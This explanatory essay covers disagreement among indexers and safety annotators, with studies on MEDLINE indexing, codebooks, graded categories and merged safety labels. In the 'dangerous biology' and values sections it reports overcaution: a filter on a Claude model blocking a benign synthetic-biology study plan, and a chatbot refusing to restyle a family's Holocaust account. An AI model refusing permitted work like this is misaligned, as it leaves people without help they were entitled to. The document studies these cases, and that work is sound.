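Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva conclude from several decades of tests that inconsistency is "an inherent feature of indexing, rather than a sporadic anomaly". They put the usual range of consistency at roughly 10% to 60%, but warn that most of the tests are too different to compare. The indexers were experts in some tests and students in others, and some knew they were being tested while others were doing their ordinary work.

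Researchers also disagree about what counts as a match. Iivonen describes comparing terms character by character, so that the singular and plural of a word count as different terms. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva gave half credit when one person wrote "librarians" and another "reference librarians". How researchers treat blanks can matter even more. In some LILACS records, neither indexer used any secondary terms. Consistency for secondary terms was 50% when Moreno Fernández and colleagues counted those records as full agreement, and under 10% when they left them out.

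With more than two indexers, one person can lower the whole group's score. In an example from Iivonen, three indexers have an average pairwise consistency of 31%. Adding a fourth, who shares no terms with the others, lowers the average to 16%, because three of the six pairs now score zero.

Figures from two studies may not be comparable even when both use the same formula. Moreno Fernández and colleagues compared LILACS's 36.6% consistency for main terms with 61.1% for MEDLINE. The MEDLINE figure appears to cover only headings for central concepts, since Funk and Reid's figure for all main headings was 48.2%. Compared with that figure, LILACS is still less consistent, but by 11.6 percentage points instead of 24.5.

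### Indexers' consistency with themselves

If carelessness caused most disagreement, indexers who indexed the same document twice would disagree with their own earlier choices about as often as with a colleague's. *A study of indexer consistency* (Hurwitz, 1969) measured these two kinds of disagreement separately. Indexers re-indexed book chapters after four to six months, when they were unlikely to remember their earlier choices. Other chapters went to a second indexer with similar background and experience.

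Iivonen made the same comparison in 1989 and found that indexers were clearly more consistent with themselves than with each other, in choosing both concepts and terms. Raya Fidel found the same pattern in how database searchers chose search terms, especially when the request was difficult. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from lasting differences in how people approach the task, which more careful work would not remove.

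### Whether consistency is a sign of quality

Cooper argued in 1969 that indexing can be consistently bad. If so, the indexers who agree most with each other do not necessarily do the best work. For example, if four indexers rely on titles and a fifth reads the whole article, the fifth will have the lowest consistency but probably the best index terms. Having the fifth indexer rely on titles too would raise consistency but probably make the indexing worse.

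Database producers still like to measure consistency, because measuring quality directly is slow and expensive. Someone has to check the terms against each document or test whether searches find the right documents. In 1981, Rolling examined whether consistency could stand in for quality. Moreno Fernández and colleagues count him among the many writers who think consistency can indicate quality.

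A reasonable argument for this view is that two people who make unrelated mistakes will rarely choose the same wrong term from a vocabulary of 48,000, so when they agree, they are probably right. The argument fails when they share a bad habit or have learned the same mistaken rule. High consistency is therefore better evidence of quality when the indexers trained separately and had no common suggestions to follow.

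Low consistency is weaker evidence of poor quality, since indexers can disagree by choosing equally good terms, such as "sowing date" and "planting date". But Reich and Biever point out that searchers who can't predict which term an indexer chose have to search for all the alternatives, which brings in more irrelevant documents.

### Automatic indexing of MEDLINE

The National Library of Medicine began giving its indexers computer-generated suggestions in 2002. Since April 2022, software has indexed MEDLINE by itself, and people check some of the results. The current program, MTIX, is a neural network trained on millions of articles that people had indexed. It replaced a largely rule-based program in 2024.

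NLM Technical Bulletin's *MTIX* (2024) compares the program's choices with those of human indexers and reports an F1 score of 74%, up from 58% for its predecessor. F1 combines precision and recall in a single figure. For two lists of terms, it is the same as Rolling's measure, so we can convert it to Hooper's. The conversion works on the library's 2014 results. *12 years on* reports an F1 of 58.1% for that year's program, which converts to 40.9%, close to the 40.85% the paper reports on Hooper's measure.

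| Consistency on Hooper's measure | Two people, 1983 | Program and people, 2014 | Program and people, selected journals, 2014 | MTIX and people, 2024 (converted) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Checktags | 75% | 62% | 71% | 77% |
| Place names | 57% | 42% | 57% | – |
| Main headings | 48% | 35% | 49% | – |
| All terms | 55% | 41% | 54% | 59% |

MTIX thus agrees with human indexers about as well as they agreed with each other in 1983, though it uses only the title and abstract and the indexers worked from the full article. The comparison somewhat overstates how well the software does. MTIX's overall score includes publication types, such as "clinical trial", on which it does especially well. Also, by 2014 indexers could see the program's suggestions before they chose their terms, and in the selected journals the program did the first round of indexing, so some of the agreement may come from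 people accepting its choices.

Only part of the remaining disagreement consists of errors by MTIX. The National Library of Medicine (2024) asked indexers to review where MTIX differed from the original human indexing of 185 articles. They judged almost two-thirds of the terms that MTIX had added to be as good as the original indexing or better, another quarter to be partly right, and 12% to be plainly wrong. Counting the equal or better terms as correct raised precision from 72% to 88%. Recall rose only from 67% to 69%, because most of the terms that MTIX had left out were real omissions.

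So a measure of consistency made the program's added terms look much worse than they were. It could also hide some errors. The reviewers examined only the terms on which MTIX and the original indexer differed, so a term both had wrongly chosen still counted as correct. Cooper's objection applies especially to a program that learned by imitating indexers, since it may have learned their recurring mistakes too.

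The library also found that MTIX does best on the terms that human indexers used most consistently, such as checktags, and worse on subheadings, where indexers differ most. Error rates for individual labels vary widely. *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs* cites an estimate that human indexers missed about 3% of randomized trials and that about 5% of their "randomized trial" labels were wrong. By contrast, 26.8% of articles with the heading "Overdiagnosis" were about something else, such as misdiagnosis or overtreatment.

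Outside researchers have been more critical of the software than the library has. *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts* (Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues, 2025) found that the headings MTIX's predecessor assigned in early 2023 represented the main concepts in only 53% of the records checked. *Assessing the performance of the National Library of Medicine's Medical Text Indexer* (Amar-Zifkin and Landry, June 2026) described a similar check of MTIX but did not yet report results.

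*Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* (Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 64 publications and concluded that MTIX is not yet fully equivalent to human indexing. People still check about a third of its records. It makes some mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. Of 1,705 records with the heading for the apple genus, 135 used "apple" figuratively or as part of a name.

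MTIX also needs many examples of a new heading before it can assign it, and the library no longer indexes enough articles by hand to supply them. When the library introduced MTIX, it planned to assign new headings by matching words and applying hand-written rules, much as the old program did, while it looked for other ways to produce examples.

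## Why annotators disagree: slips, unclear texts, unclear definitions and differing values

Carelessness explains only part of the disagreement between indexers, and the same seems true of people and AI models that label texts for safety. They disagree for four main reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

### Four causes

A slip is a mistake in carrying out the task, such as misreading a text or judging the wrong part of it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports slips in DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people each rated for safety. The raters were supposed to judge the chatbot's final reply, but some marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful. Researchers can catch slips by including test items with known answers, or by asking people to recheck labels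 that nobody else chose.

A text is unclear when it leaves out something the label depends on. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), a psychiatrist who rated chatbot replies explained that the same reply could help one patient and harm another. Raters therefore had to imagine the recipient, and the psychiatrist pointed out that "I might imagine a different person than you do". More context, such as the earlier messages in the conversation, would help. If no more context exists, annotators need a way to record that they can't tell which label applies.

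A definition is unclear when the codebook doesn't settle whether a category covers a case. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a ban on "offensive language" that doesn't specify whether a teacher may quote such language in a lesson. A better codebook would settle the question.

Annotators who understand the text and the rules in the same way can still disagree because their values differ. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, describe a user who asked a chatbot to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis. The chatbot declined. Of the AI models that judged its reply, one supported the refusal and another supported the family's freedom to do what it liked with its own text. Careful human readers could easily disagree about this too. Someone has to decide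 whose judgment counts, and should do so openly instead of leaving it to whichever annotator labels the text.

The cause of a disagreement can be hard to identify. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to rate AI-generated images, including one of a man covered in red, made from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping". The raters could see the prompt, yet 28 of them marked the image as violent and only 4 as not harmful. Some commented that other people would take the paint for blood. These raters needed a rule about whether to judge the image with or without its prompt, rather than more context.

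Unclear definitions are also hard to separate from differing values. Oesterling and colleagues cite a rule in Anthropic's published principles for its models, under which replies should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Anyone who makes this rule more precise has to favor one idea of brotherhood over others.

### What is unclear about "dangerous biology"

Suppose a codebook tells annotators to flag "dangerous biology" without defining it. The category is vague because danger comes in degrees. An answer to the vaccine question could explain in general terms why some strains grow poorly, or it could give exact conditions for growing them. Two annotators may agree that the exact conditions are more dangerous but disagree about how dangerous a text must be to be flagged. A codebook can reduce this problem by basing the decision on something annotators can see in the text,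 such as whether it asks for quantities or temperatures.

The category also overlaps with its neighbors. Bacteria make some toxins, so a question about purifying one of these toxins could count as dangerous biology or dangerous chemistry. If annotators can choose only one label, they may choose different ones even when they agree about the danger. This matters a great deal if a filter blocks one category and gives a warning for the other, but hardly at all if it treats them alike. The designer can allow both labels or state which has priority.

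The hardest problem is that "dangerous" can describe the subject of a request, what an answer would make possible, or what the asker wants to do. Zhang and colleagues found that a filter on Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus model had blocked a request for a synthetic biology study plan. A bioweapons developer would also need to learn this subject, but nothing about the request suggests a harmful purpose. An annotator who judges by subject might flag it, while one who judges by intent would not.

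OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, has a similar problem. It tells models to assume users have good intentions and also restricts risky information. Zhang and colleagues found requests where answering would break the safety rules and refusing would break the rule about good intentions. An annotator can't resolve such a conflict by reading more carefully.

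A codebook can avoid some of this by asking separately what the request is about, what a good answer would let someone do, and whether the text gives any evidence of the asker's purpose. Annotators may still disagree, but the designer can see which question they disagree on.

### Whether more rules remove disagreement

Wilson's point that a list of instructions is never complete has a more general version in philosophy. According to Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart*, Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of "open texture" in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) explains that however tightly we define a term, there are always possible cases, perhaps remote ones, where there is no right answer about whether it applies. For example, a codebook might define biology as the study of living things and viruses. That covers influenza, but it leaves open whether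 biology includes the study of a synthetic molecule that copies itself and contains no DNA or RNA.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule against vehicles in a park clearly forbids ordinary cars, but the people who wrote it may never have thought about a child's electric toy car. Hart pointed out that they would then also not have decided how much peace and quiet to give up for children's fun, so whoever applies the rule to the toy car has to decide for them. The people who write a safety codebook are in the same position when a new laboratory technique appears.

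Open texture guarantees that some cases will remain unsettled, but not how many. A good rule might settle 99 disputes out of 100. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* also criticizes Waismann for apparently assuming that only definitions can draw boundaries. A codebook can draw them with worked examples and records of past decisions too.

New rules often replace one disagreement with another. If we replace "dangerous biology" with "requests for instructions on growing a virus that infects people", annotators no longer need to argue about how dangerous the vaccine question is, but they may argue about whether "How do manufacturers grow influenza virus?" asks for instructions or for an explanation. The new rule is still an improvement if fewer texts' labels depend on the new question than on the old one.

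Rules can also conflict. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, consider an annotator who uses a set of principles to choose the better of two replies. The principles may all favor the same reply, conflict, or favor neither. In the last two cases, the annotator has to use discretion. So adding a principle can settle a case where the existing ones favored neither reply, but it can also create a conflict where there was none. For example, "be cautious about pathogens" favors a guarded reply to the vaccine question, and adding "help people who make medicines" creates a conflict because it favors a fuller reply.

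*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) reports that Buyl and colleagues found that the principles conflicted or gave no direction in a large portion of the data used to train models. Annotators also disagreed in cases where the principles agreed. Adding rules would not resolve those disagreements, because the annotators were misreading or ignoring the existing ones.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rewriting a rule makes AI models apply it more consistently. Five models judged whether chatbot replies complied with each of 56 rules from Anthropic's principles. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

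They then had AI models rewrite five rules that were especially open to interpretation. To measure the effect, they asked one model to apply each rule in 12 ways borrowed from legal interpretation, such as reading it narrowly or broadly. Their disagreement score is 0 when all 12 readings give the same answer and 1 when they split evenly. The original rules scored between 0.27 and 0.41 on average, and the rewritten ones between 0.02 and 0.10.

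One of the rewritten rules shows why we should be cautious about this improvement. The original required a reply to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the new version only required it not to "promote or condone" them. A reply that helps someone fix a spreadsheet arguably breaks the original rule, because it doesn't discourage or oppose any of these things, but it clearly satisfies the new one. He and colleagues tested the rules on 5,000 ordinary conversations, probably few of them about torture, so much of the improvement probably came from conversations where the rule was irrelevant. Disagreement over the hard cases could have stayed just as high without much effect on the average.

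The new version is also easier to satisfy, since a neutral history of torture would meet it. Most of the seven people who compared the selected rewrites with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning. Even so, He and colleagues warn that a more consistent rule may not be the one its author intended.

Disagreement can show where a set of rules needs work. Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another, such as business interests against following instructions. Twelve models from four companies answered them, and another model scored how strongly each answer favored each value. When the scores for a request varied widely, the researchers treated this as a possible sign of a problem in the rules.

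Five of the models were OpenAI's and shared the Model Spec, so the researchers could check their answers against it. All five broke the rules on 1.1% of a random sample of requests, and on 5.1% of the requests where they disagreed strongly. When the researchers read such cases, they found contradictions and ambiguous wording in the Model Spec. But at least one answer was acceptable in about 95% of the high-disagreement requests, so disagreement between models is a reason to check the rules but doesn't prove that they are faulty. The requests were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't apply to ordinary traffic.

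The three models that judged compliance disagreed too. Each pair gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of 5,000 answers, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One model identified nothing false in the chatbot's curriculum, while another classed leaving out established theories as inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the rules, not oversights.

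A codebook's author could use the same method on a small scale by having several models label a few hundred texts, reading the ones they label differently and revising the rules. The author would then need to test the revised codebook on new texts, including many difficult ones. Hudon's work with indexers, like Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva's, suggests that longer definitions may not help, at least for people who are new to them.

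### Working out the cause from the labels

Asking annotators why they disagree is expensive, and people often give poor accounts of how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead tried to work out each annotator's unwritten rules from their labels.

They began with BeaverTails, a large collection of prompts and chatbot replies labeled safe or unsafe. An AI model listed the safety-relevant words and phrases in it, and the researchers merged similar ones into 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". Software then marked which concepts appeared in each text. For each annotator, the researchers fitted a simple model that treats a text as safe unless certain concepts, or combinations of them, appear. Comparing two annotators' models shows what one annotator objects to and the other does not.

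To test the method, the researchers told an AI model to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. The fitted rules correctly showed the difference. On BeaverTails texts about drugs and weapons, the rules predicted the labels of five AI annotators with 71% to 83% accuracy.

Any two of these five AI annotators gave conflicting labels to between 10% and 20% of the texts. BeaverTails comes without detailed labeling guidelines, so unclear definitions may explain much of this disagreement. The percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often each model chose "unsafe". If each model chose it half the time, the percentages correspond to kappas of 0.6 to 0.8, but if each chose it 10% of the time, kappa would be at most 0.44. Oesterling and colleagues suggest that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if different people relabeled the dataset. This estimate is speculative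 because it assumes that people disagree with each other at least as much as these models do.

For DICES, the researchers added concepts that describe what the chatbot did, then compared each rater's rules with rules fitted to experts' labels. This is how they found the raters who had judged the whole conversation. They also found some who objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, and others who objected when it asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The experts had labeled both kinds of reply safe. Oesterling and colleagues thought the instructions were unclear about both.

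The method shows what annotators disagree about, but the researchers had to infer the causes by comparing the rules with the instructions. For example, a rater who flags every conversation with a harmful user may have missed an instruction, or may believe that a friendly reply to such a user is itself harmful. Random slips follow no rule, so the method can't find them. The researchers' classification has no separate category for unclear texts, so disagreements about them would probably fall into another category.

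The same caution applies to differences between groups. When a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, raters with a college education tended to call the reply unsafe, while those with a high school education or less tended to call it safe. Oesterling and colleagues present this as a difference in perspective. The disagreement might reflect different values, but it might equally reflect different beliefs about how risky the advice was.

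### Three psychiatrists

To test whether experts agree more than volunteers do, Jafari and colleagues had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 replies from four AI models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, likelihood of harm, and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the reply conveyed the limits of what an AI can do. They first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practicing on examples.

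The psychiatrists agreed very little. The study's main measure was the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the replies. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor, and here they ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which is worse than chance. Ratings deviated by an average of 0.60 points for replies that risked encouraging suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 points for replies about ADHD.

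Most of the disagreement about boundaries came from one strict rater, who gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. The most lenient rater gave 170 replies a 4, and the strict rater gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, the strict rater said that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The lenient rater was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy.

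Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had different clinical philosophies, and they doubt that more training or discussion could have resolved these differences. In their view, agreement would have required someone to give up a defensible position, and long discussion might have produced only conformity.

This is probably right about the psychiatrists' values, but it underestimates what a codebook can do. If a rule had said that a 4 requires an explicit reminder, the lenient rater could have followed it without agreeing with it, just as judges apply laws they would have voted against. Agreement on boundaries would probably have risen sharply. Whoever wrote the rule, rather than the raters, would then have decided what chatbots owe their users, but at least everyone could have seen how that decision was made.

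The disagreement may also have more ordinary causes. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so we can't tell whether they would have given the same scores a second time. The paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor in one passage, but in another it describes high harm scores as meaning more harm. If the psychiatrists were also unsure about this, some of their disagreement about harm did not come from differences in clinical philosophy. With only three psychiatrists, the study can show that experts sometimes disagree this much, but not how often.

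### Averaging disagreement or keeping it

Researchers usually deal with disagreement by taking an average or a majority vote. Both methods work well for independent slips. If each annotator mislabels 10% of texts at random, a majority of three will be wrong about 2.8% of the time and a majority of five about 0.9% of the time. Neither method corrects a misunderstanding that most annotators share.

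Combining annotators' labels does not resolve a difference in values either. If 60% of people consider a reply harmful and 40% don't, the majority of a random panel of 101 will call it harmful about 98% of the time. The result looks almost certain, but 40% of people still disagree with it. Jafari and colleagues therefore call averaging a policy choice, and note that the average of three clinical philosophies may be one that no clinician holds.

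In 2013, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty introduced CrowdTruth, an approach that treats disagreement between annotators as information. They argued that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity, which a single label hides. Aroyo later helped to create the DICES dataset, which keeps every rater's label along with details such as age and education. Demographic factors predicted disagreement in DICES, which we would not expect if random slips were the only cause. For most demographic groups, Oesterling and colleagues found rules that identified replies the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A filter trained on majority votes would be trained to treat those replies as safe.

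Annotators also disagree more about some texts than others. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) examined four collections of online posts that people had rated for qualities such as violence and offensiveness. Depending on the collection, raters were unanimous on only 0.5% to 36% of posts. The lowest figure is partly due to the number of raters, since that collection had about 32 per post and a single dissenter prevents unanimity. The stronger evidence is that all four AI models in the study were less certain about the posts that divided people more.

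Soft labels keep this information by recording the proportion of annotators who chose each category. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) used them to train a Polish safety filter with five categories, including hate and crime. More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 texts, averaging seven or eight ratings per text. If 66% of a text's raters called it hateful, the filter learned to give it a score near 66%, whereas a majority vote would have treated it like a text that everyone called hateful.

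Wróbel and colleagues chose not to report agreement between the volunteers because they think such measures depend on each text having one correct label. This reason is weak, because kappa and alpha compare annotators with each other and need no correct label. A low value would have shown users of the filter how contested a category was.

Soft labels don't show why raters disagreed. An even split could mean the raters were careless, the text was unclear or people hold opposing values. A split among only a few raters is also an imprecise estimate. If four out of eight volunteers call a text hateful, the share in the population they come from could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%.

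The strongest practical objection to keeping disagreement is that a filter has to decide how to treat each text. Bielik Guard's makers also had to resolve disagreement when they scored their filter. They counted a text as belonging to a category if at least 60% of raters had put it there. A text with eight ratings therefore needs five votes, so one volunteer can change the reference label. When they tested the filter on real user prompts, two people judged each flagged text and a third settled any disagreement.

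This is a good reason to choose a threshold eventually, but not to discard the individual labels first. Once a dataset contains only majority votes, nobody can find the texts that divided people, set a different threshold or send contested cases to a human reviewer, as Jafari and colleagues recommend. Keeping the individual labels takes little extra work, since the annotators have already supplied them.

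However, the proportions can't determine where to set the threshold. A soft label of 66% means two-thirds of raters considered a text hateful, not that it has a 66% chance of causing harm. Wróbel and colleagues changed only the threshold for crime between two versions of their smaller filter. Precision on ordinary user prompts rose from 67% to 78%, but recall on a collection of toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, fell from 70% to 56%. They preferred the new version because false alarms make users lose trust in a filter. Someone more worried about missed prompts about crime could choose the old one given the same labels.

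## Why errors gather at the boundary of a topic

A borderline item is a text that careful annotators classify differently even when they use the same codebook. Such texts may be a small part of what a filter checks, but they can account for most of the disagreement about how to classify those texts. Psychologists found the same pattern in the 1970s with everyday categories such as furniture and fruit.

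### Chairs, cucumbers and bookends

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category, for example whether an apple is a fruit. The students answered the same questions again weeks later. A separate group rated how typical each item was of its category.

The students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, about very typical items (a chair as furniture) and unrelated ones (a cucumber as furniture). They disagreed about items in between, such as bookends. In one category, 2% to 5% of answers went against the majority for items with a typicality rating above 8.5 out of 10, compared with 13% to 47% for items rated between 6.4 and 8.3.

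Students also changed their minds about borderline items up to 22% of the time, according to *Categories and Concepts*, a psychology textbook chapter from Noba. Like Iivonen's indexers, they were still more consistent with their own earlier answers than with each other's.

Many psychologists conclude that category membership is graded, so that bookends, for example, are furniture to some degree. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership and Vagueness*, argues that prototype theory can explain this, because it holds that people judge an item by how closely it resembles an idealized member of the category, and resemblance comes in degrees.

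*A Re-examination of Graded Membership in Animal and Artifact Categories* objects that such data may show only that typicality is graded. A penguin is an atypical bird, but it is still fully a bird. People can also disagree about a question that has a definite answer if some of them don't know it. A zoologist can tell us whether a sponge is an animal, but it is hard to see what an expert on bookends would know that the students didn't. Someone writing a codebook therefore has to look up the answer for cases like the sponge and make a decision for cases like the bookends.

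### A model of annotators' cut-off points

A simple model shows why disagreement gathers at the boundary even if nobody is careless. Suppose we can place texts on a scale by how much practical detail they request about growing a virus. Each annotator flags every text above a personal cut-off point, and these cut-offs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around their mean. If a share p of annotators would flag a text, two annotators chosen at random will disagree about it with this probability:

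disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

Half of the annotators flag a text at the mean cut-off, so two annotators chosen at random disagree about it 50% of the time. At one standard deviation above the mean, 84% flag the text and disagreement falls to about 27%. At two, 98% flag it and disagreement falls to about 4%. Disagreement is the same at equal distances below the mean. If texts are spread evenly along the scale, 73% of all disagreements concern texts within one standard deviation of the mean cut-off, and 97% concern texts within two.

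Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, fitted a curve of this kind to McCloskey and Glucksberg's data, using typicality as the scale. The curve explained about 86% of the variance in how many people accepted each item. Some of that fit came from easy items, such as "car" as an animal. For the 324 items that people accepted between 5% and 95% of the time, the correlation between predicted and actual shares was 0.85, so the curve explained about 72% of the variance.

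The model needs one change, because people with fixed cut-offs would never change their minds. In *The construction of categorization judgments*, Koriat and Sorka (2015) suggest that people decide on the spot, using the few considerations that come to mind. Someone asked whether an olive is a fruit might compare it with an apple, then with a plum, and then remember that olives don't usually go in fruit salad. On another day, the same person might think of different things and give the opposite answer.

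We can allow for this by letting each annotator's cut-off vary around a personal average. If people reverse their answers 22% of the time for an item at the mean cut-off, and both kinds of variation are normally distributed, then lasting differences between people make up about three-quarters of the variance in cut-offs, and wavering by individuals makes up the rest. This rough estimate suggests that asking the same annotator twice would reveal much less of the disagreement than asking two annotators.

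### What a single scale leaves out

Texts can differ in more than one way. In an earlier study, Hampton described an animal that was born to two zebras but looked and behaved like a horse because of a special diet. Only a third of people said it was really a zebra. The rest gave its appearance more weight than its parentage, and a single scale from "horse" to "zebra" doesn't capture that choice. Annotators face a similar choice when a request has a dangerous subject but seems to have an innocent purpose.

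Hampton's 1998 analysis also found 36 items far from the curve. Fewer people accepted a whale as a fish than its typicality predicted, and more people accepted a tomato as a fruit. Appearance seems to have influenced typicality ratings more than membership decisions. Other items fit another category better. For example, people may have rejected a stove as furniture because they thought of it as an appliance. A biology filter that scores texts by resemblance could make both kinds of mistake, flagging a question about computer viruses and passing a biological question worded like engineering.

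The model also assumes that most annotators' cut-offs are close to the mean. If the annotators hold opposing values, their cut-offs may form two clusters instead. Suppose half have a cut-off of 30 on a 100-point scale and the other half 70. Every text between 30 and 70 will then split the panel evenly, and that region is too wide to call a boundary. The model doesn't account for slips either, since an annotator can misread a clear text.

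### How the choice of texts changes the agreement figure

An overall agreement rate depends on the sample as well as the annotators, because annotators agree much less on borderline texts than on clear ones. Suppose two annotators agree on 98% of clear texts and 65% of borderline ones. If 5% of the sample is borderline, they agree on about 96% of all texts (0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 65%). If half of the sample is borderline, the same annotators using the same codebook agree on only 81.5%.

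Even in the first sample, where only one item in 20 is borderline, those items cause nearly half of the disagreements. In the second sample, they cause about 95%. A team could therefore raise its agreement figure by adding easy texts, without making its annotators more reliable. It could also make a good codebook look poor by testing it only on hard cases.

Agreement figures are more informative when researchers report them separately for clear and borderline items, along with the share of each in the texts the filter will process. People other than the two annotators should decide which items are borderline. If researchers count an item as borderline whenever the annotators disagreed about it, agreement on the clear items will be 100% by definition.

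McCloskey and Glucksberg's results need the same caution. For about two-thirds of the items that Hampton analyzed, at least 5% of answers went against the majority, but the lists contained many uncertain cases. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often people disagree in ordinary life, though it is good evidence of where they disagree.

### Which categories people confuse

A scheme with many categories has many boundaries. In the Comparative Manifesto Project, which political scientists use to estimate parties' positions, trained coders divide each party's manifesto into short statements and assign each one to a policy category. In *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011) asked trained coders to label sample texts, compared the results with the project's master coding, and called misclassification "a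 serious and systemic problem". Nearly every manifesto in the project's data had only one coder, so users of the data had little chance of noticing the errors.

Some categories are very close together. *Day 3*, a set of lecture slides by Benoit (2011), shows a paragraph from a New Zealand manifesto with three statements about unemployment. The master coding assigns a remark that people without jobs are a waste of productive effort to productivity, support for full employment to economic goals, and a refusal to accept unemployment as a "balancing factor" to labor groups. Coders could easily understand all three statements and still choose different categories.

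Such errors don't necessarily cancel out. The project calculates a left-right score by subtracting the share of left-wing statements from the share of right-wing ones. In one test, the master coding gave a score of 25.2, while the median coder's score was about 6. Confusing two categories doesn't change the score if both count as right-wing, but it does if only one of them counts as right-wing. If coders scatter the statements in a strongly right-wing text across other categories, its score tends to move toward the center.

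A much larger study, from November 2026, shows exactly which labels annotators confused. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding with Judgment*, built a dataset of requests to AI models, many with images, and of possible answers. For each one, annotators chose one of four actions:

- Allow: give ordinary help.
- Warn: help, but with a warning or restriction.
- Review: first check a missing fact that determines whether help is permissible.
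- Refuse: withhold help that the rules prohibit.

For example, suppose a user asks where the elevator in a building is, and the photo shows flames. A good answer would warn the user and give directions to a safe way out. If the user asks about a fire extinguisher with an illegible label, the right action is to review, because somebody has to find out what kind it is.

Two annotators separately labeled each of 27,819 cases. They agreed on 85.5%, with a kappa of 0.755, and disagreed on 4,032. The last column of the table shows how the disagreements would have been distributed if the annotators had chosen actions at random, using each as often as they actually did.

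| The two labels | Disagreements | Share of disagreements | Share expected by chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Allow and warn | 1,468 | 36% | 32% |
| Warn and refuse | 986 | 24% | 8% |
| Allow and review | 697 | 17% | 22% |
| Warn and review | 518 | 13% | 6% |
| Review and refuse | 281 | 7% | 5% |
| Allow and refuse | 82 | 2% | 28% |

If we order the actions as allow, warn, review, refuse, 56% of the disagreements are between neighboring actions, only modestly more than the 43% expected by chance. Annotators almost never split between "allow" and "refuse", as the cut-off model predicts, but they often split between "warn" and "refuse", which are two steps apart.

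The order of the actions is probably wrong. "Allow", "warn" and "refuse" differ in how much they restrict help, whereas "review" means that a fact is missing, which can happen at any level of danger. Among the disagreements that don't involve "review", 97% are between adjacent actions, compared with 59% by chance. So disagreements do gather between adjacent actions, provided that the actions lie on one scale.

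These percentages do not measure how often people would disagree about ordinary traffic. Many of the cases came from collections of safety tests, and the researchers created others by changing one detail of a case to see whether the right action changed.

### Merging categories

Mikhaylov and colleagues recommended significantly simplifying the manifesto scheme. Merging two categories removes every disagreement about which of the two a text belongs in, but how much the coding really improves depends on which categories are merged.

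We can use He, Cheng and colleagues' counts to calculate how combining their four actions changes agreement. Combining "allow" with "warn" as "proceed", and "review" with "refuse" as "withhold", raises percent agreement from 85.5% to 91.8%, but kappa rises only from 0.755 to 0.78, because chance agreement is higher with two categories. Keeping "allow" separate and combining the other three gives almost the same percent agreement, 91.9%, but a kappa of 0.83.

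The second merger seems better in theory but may be worse for users. A filter that blocked everything in the combined category would refuse requests that needed only a warning, including the one about the elevator. The first merger also has a drawback, since the filter could no longer distinguish answers that need a warning from those that don't.

Merging also makes a filter look more accurate. He, Cheng and colleagues trained a filter called JudiAct, which had an average F1 of 75% for requests across the four actions. When they scored it on "proceed" and "withhold" alone, its F1 was 88%. The second task is easier, so a higher score on it doesn't show that a filter is better than one scored on all four actions.

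### Adding an "unsure" class

An "unsure" class lets annotators avoid a forced choice, but it replaces one boundary with two. Suppose each annotator in the cut-off model answers "unsure" about texts within half a standard deviation of their own cut-off. For a text at the mean cut-off, 38% will be unsure, 31% will flag it and 31% will pass it. Two annotators will now give different answers 66% of the time, up from 50%, but one will flag the text while the other passes it only 19% of the time, down from 50%.

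People can often tell when they are near a boundary. Koriat and Sorka found that people answered more slowly and with less confidence on items the group disagreed about. A labeling program could use response times to find borderline texts without asking labelers whether they were unsure.

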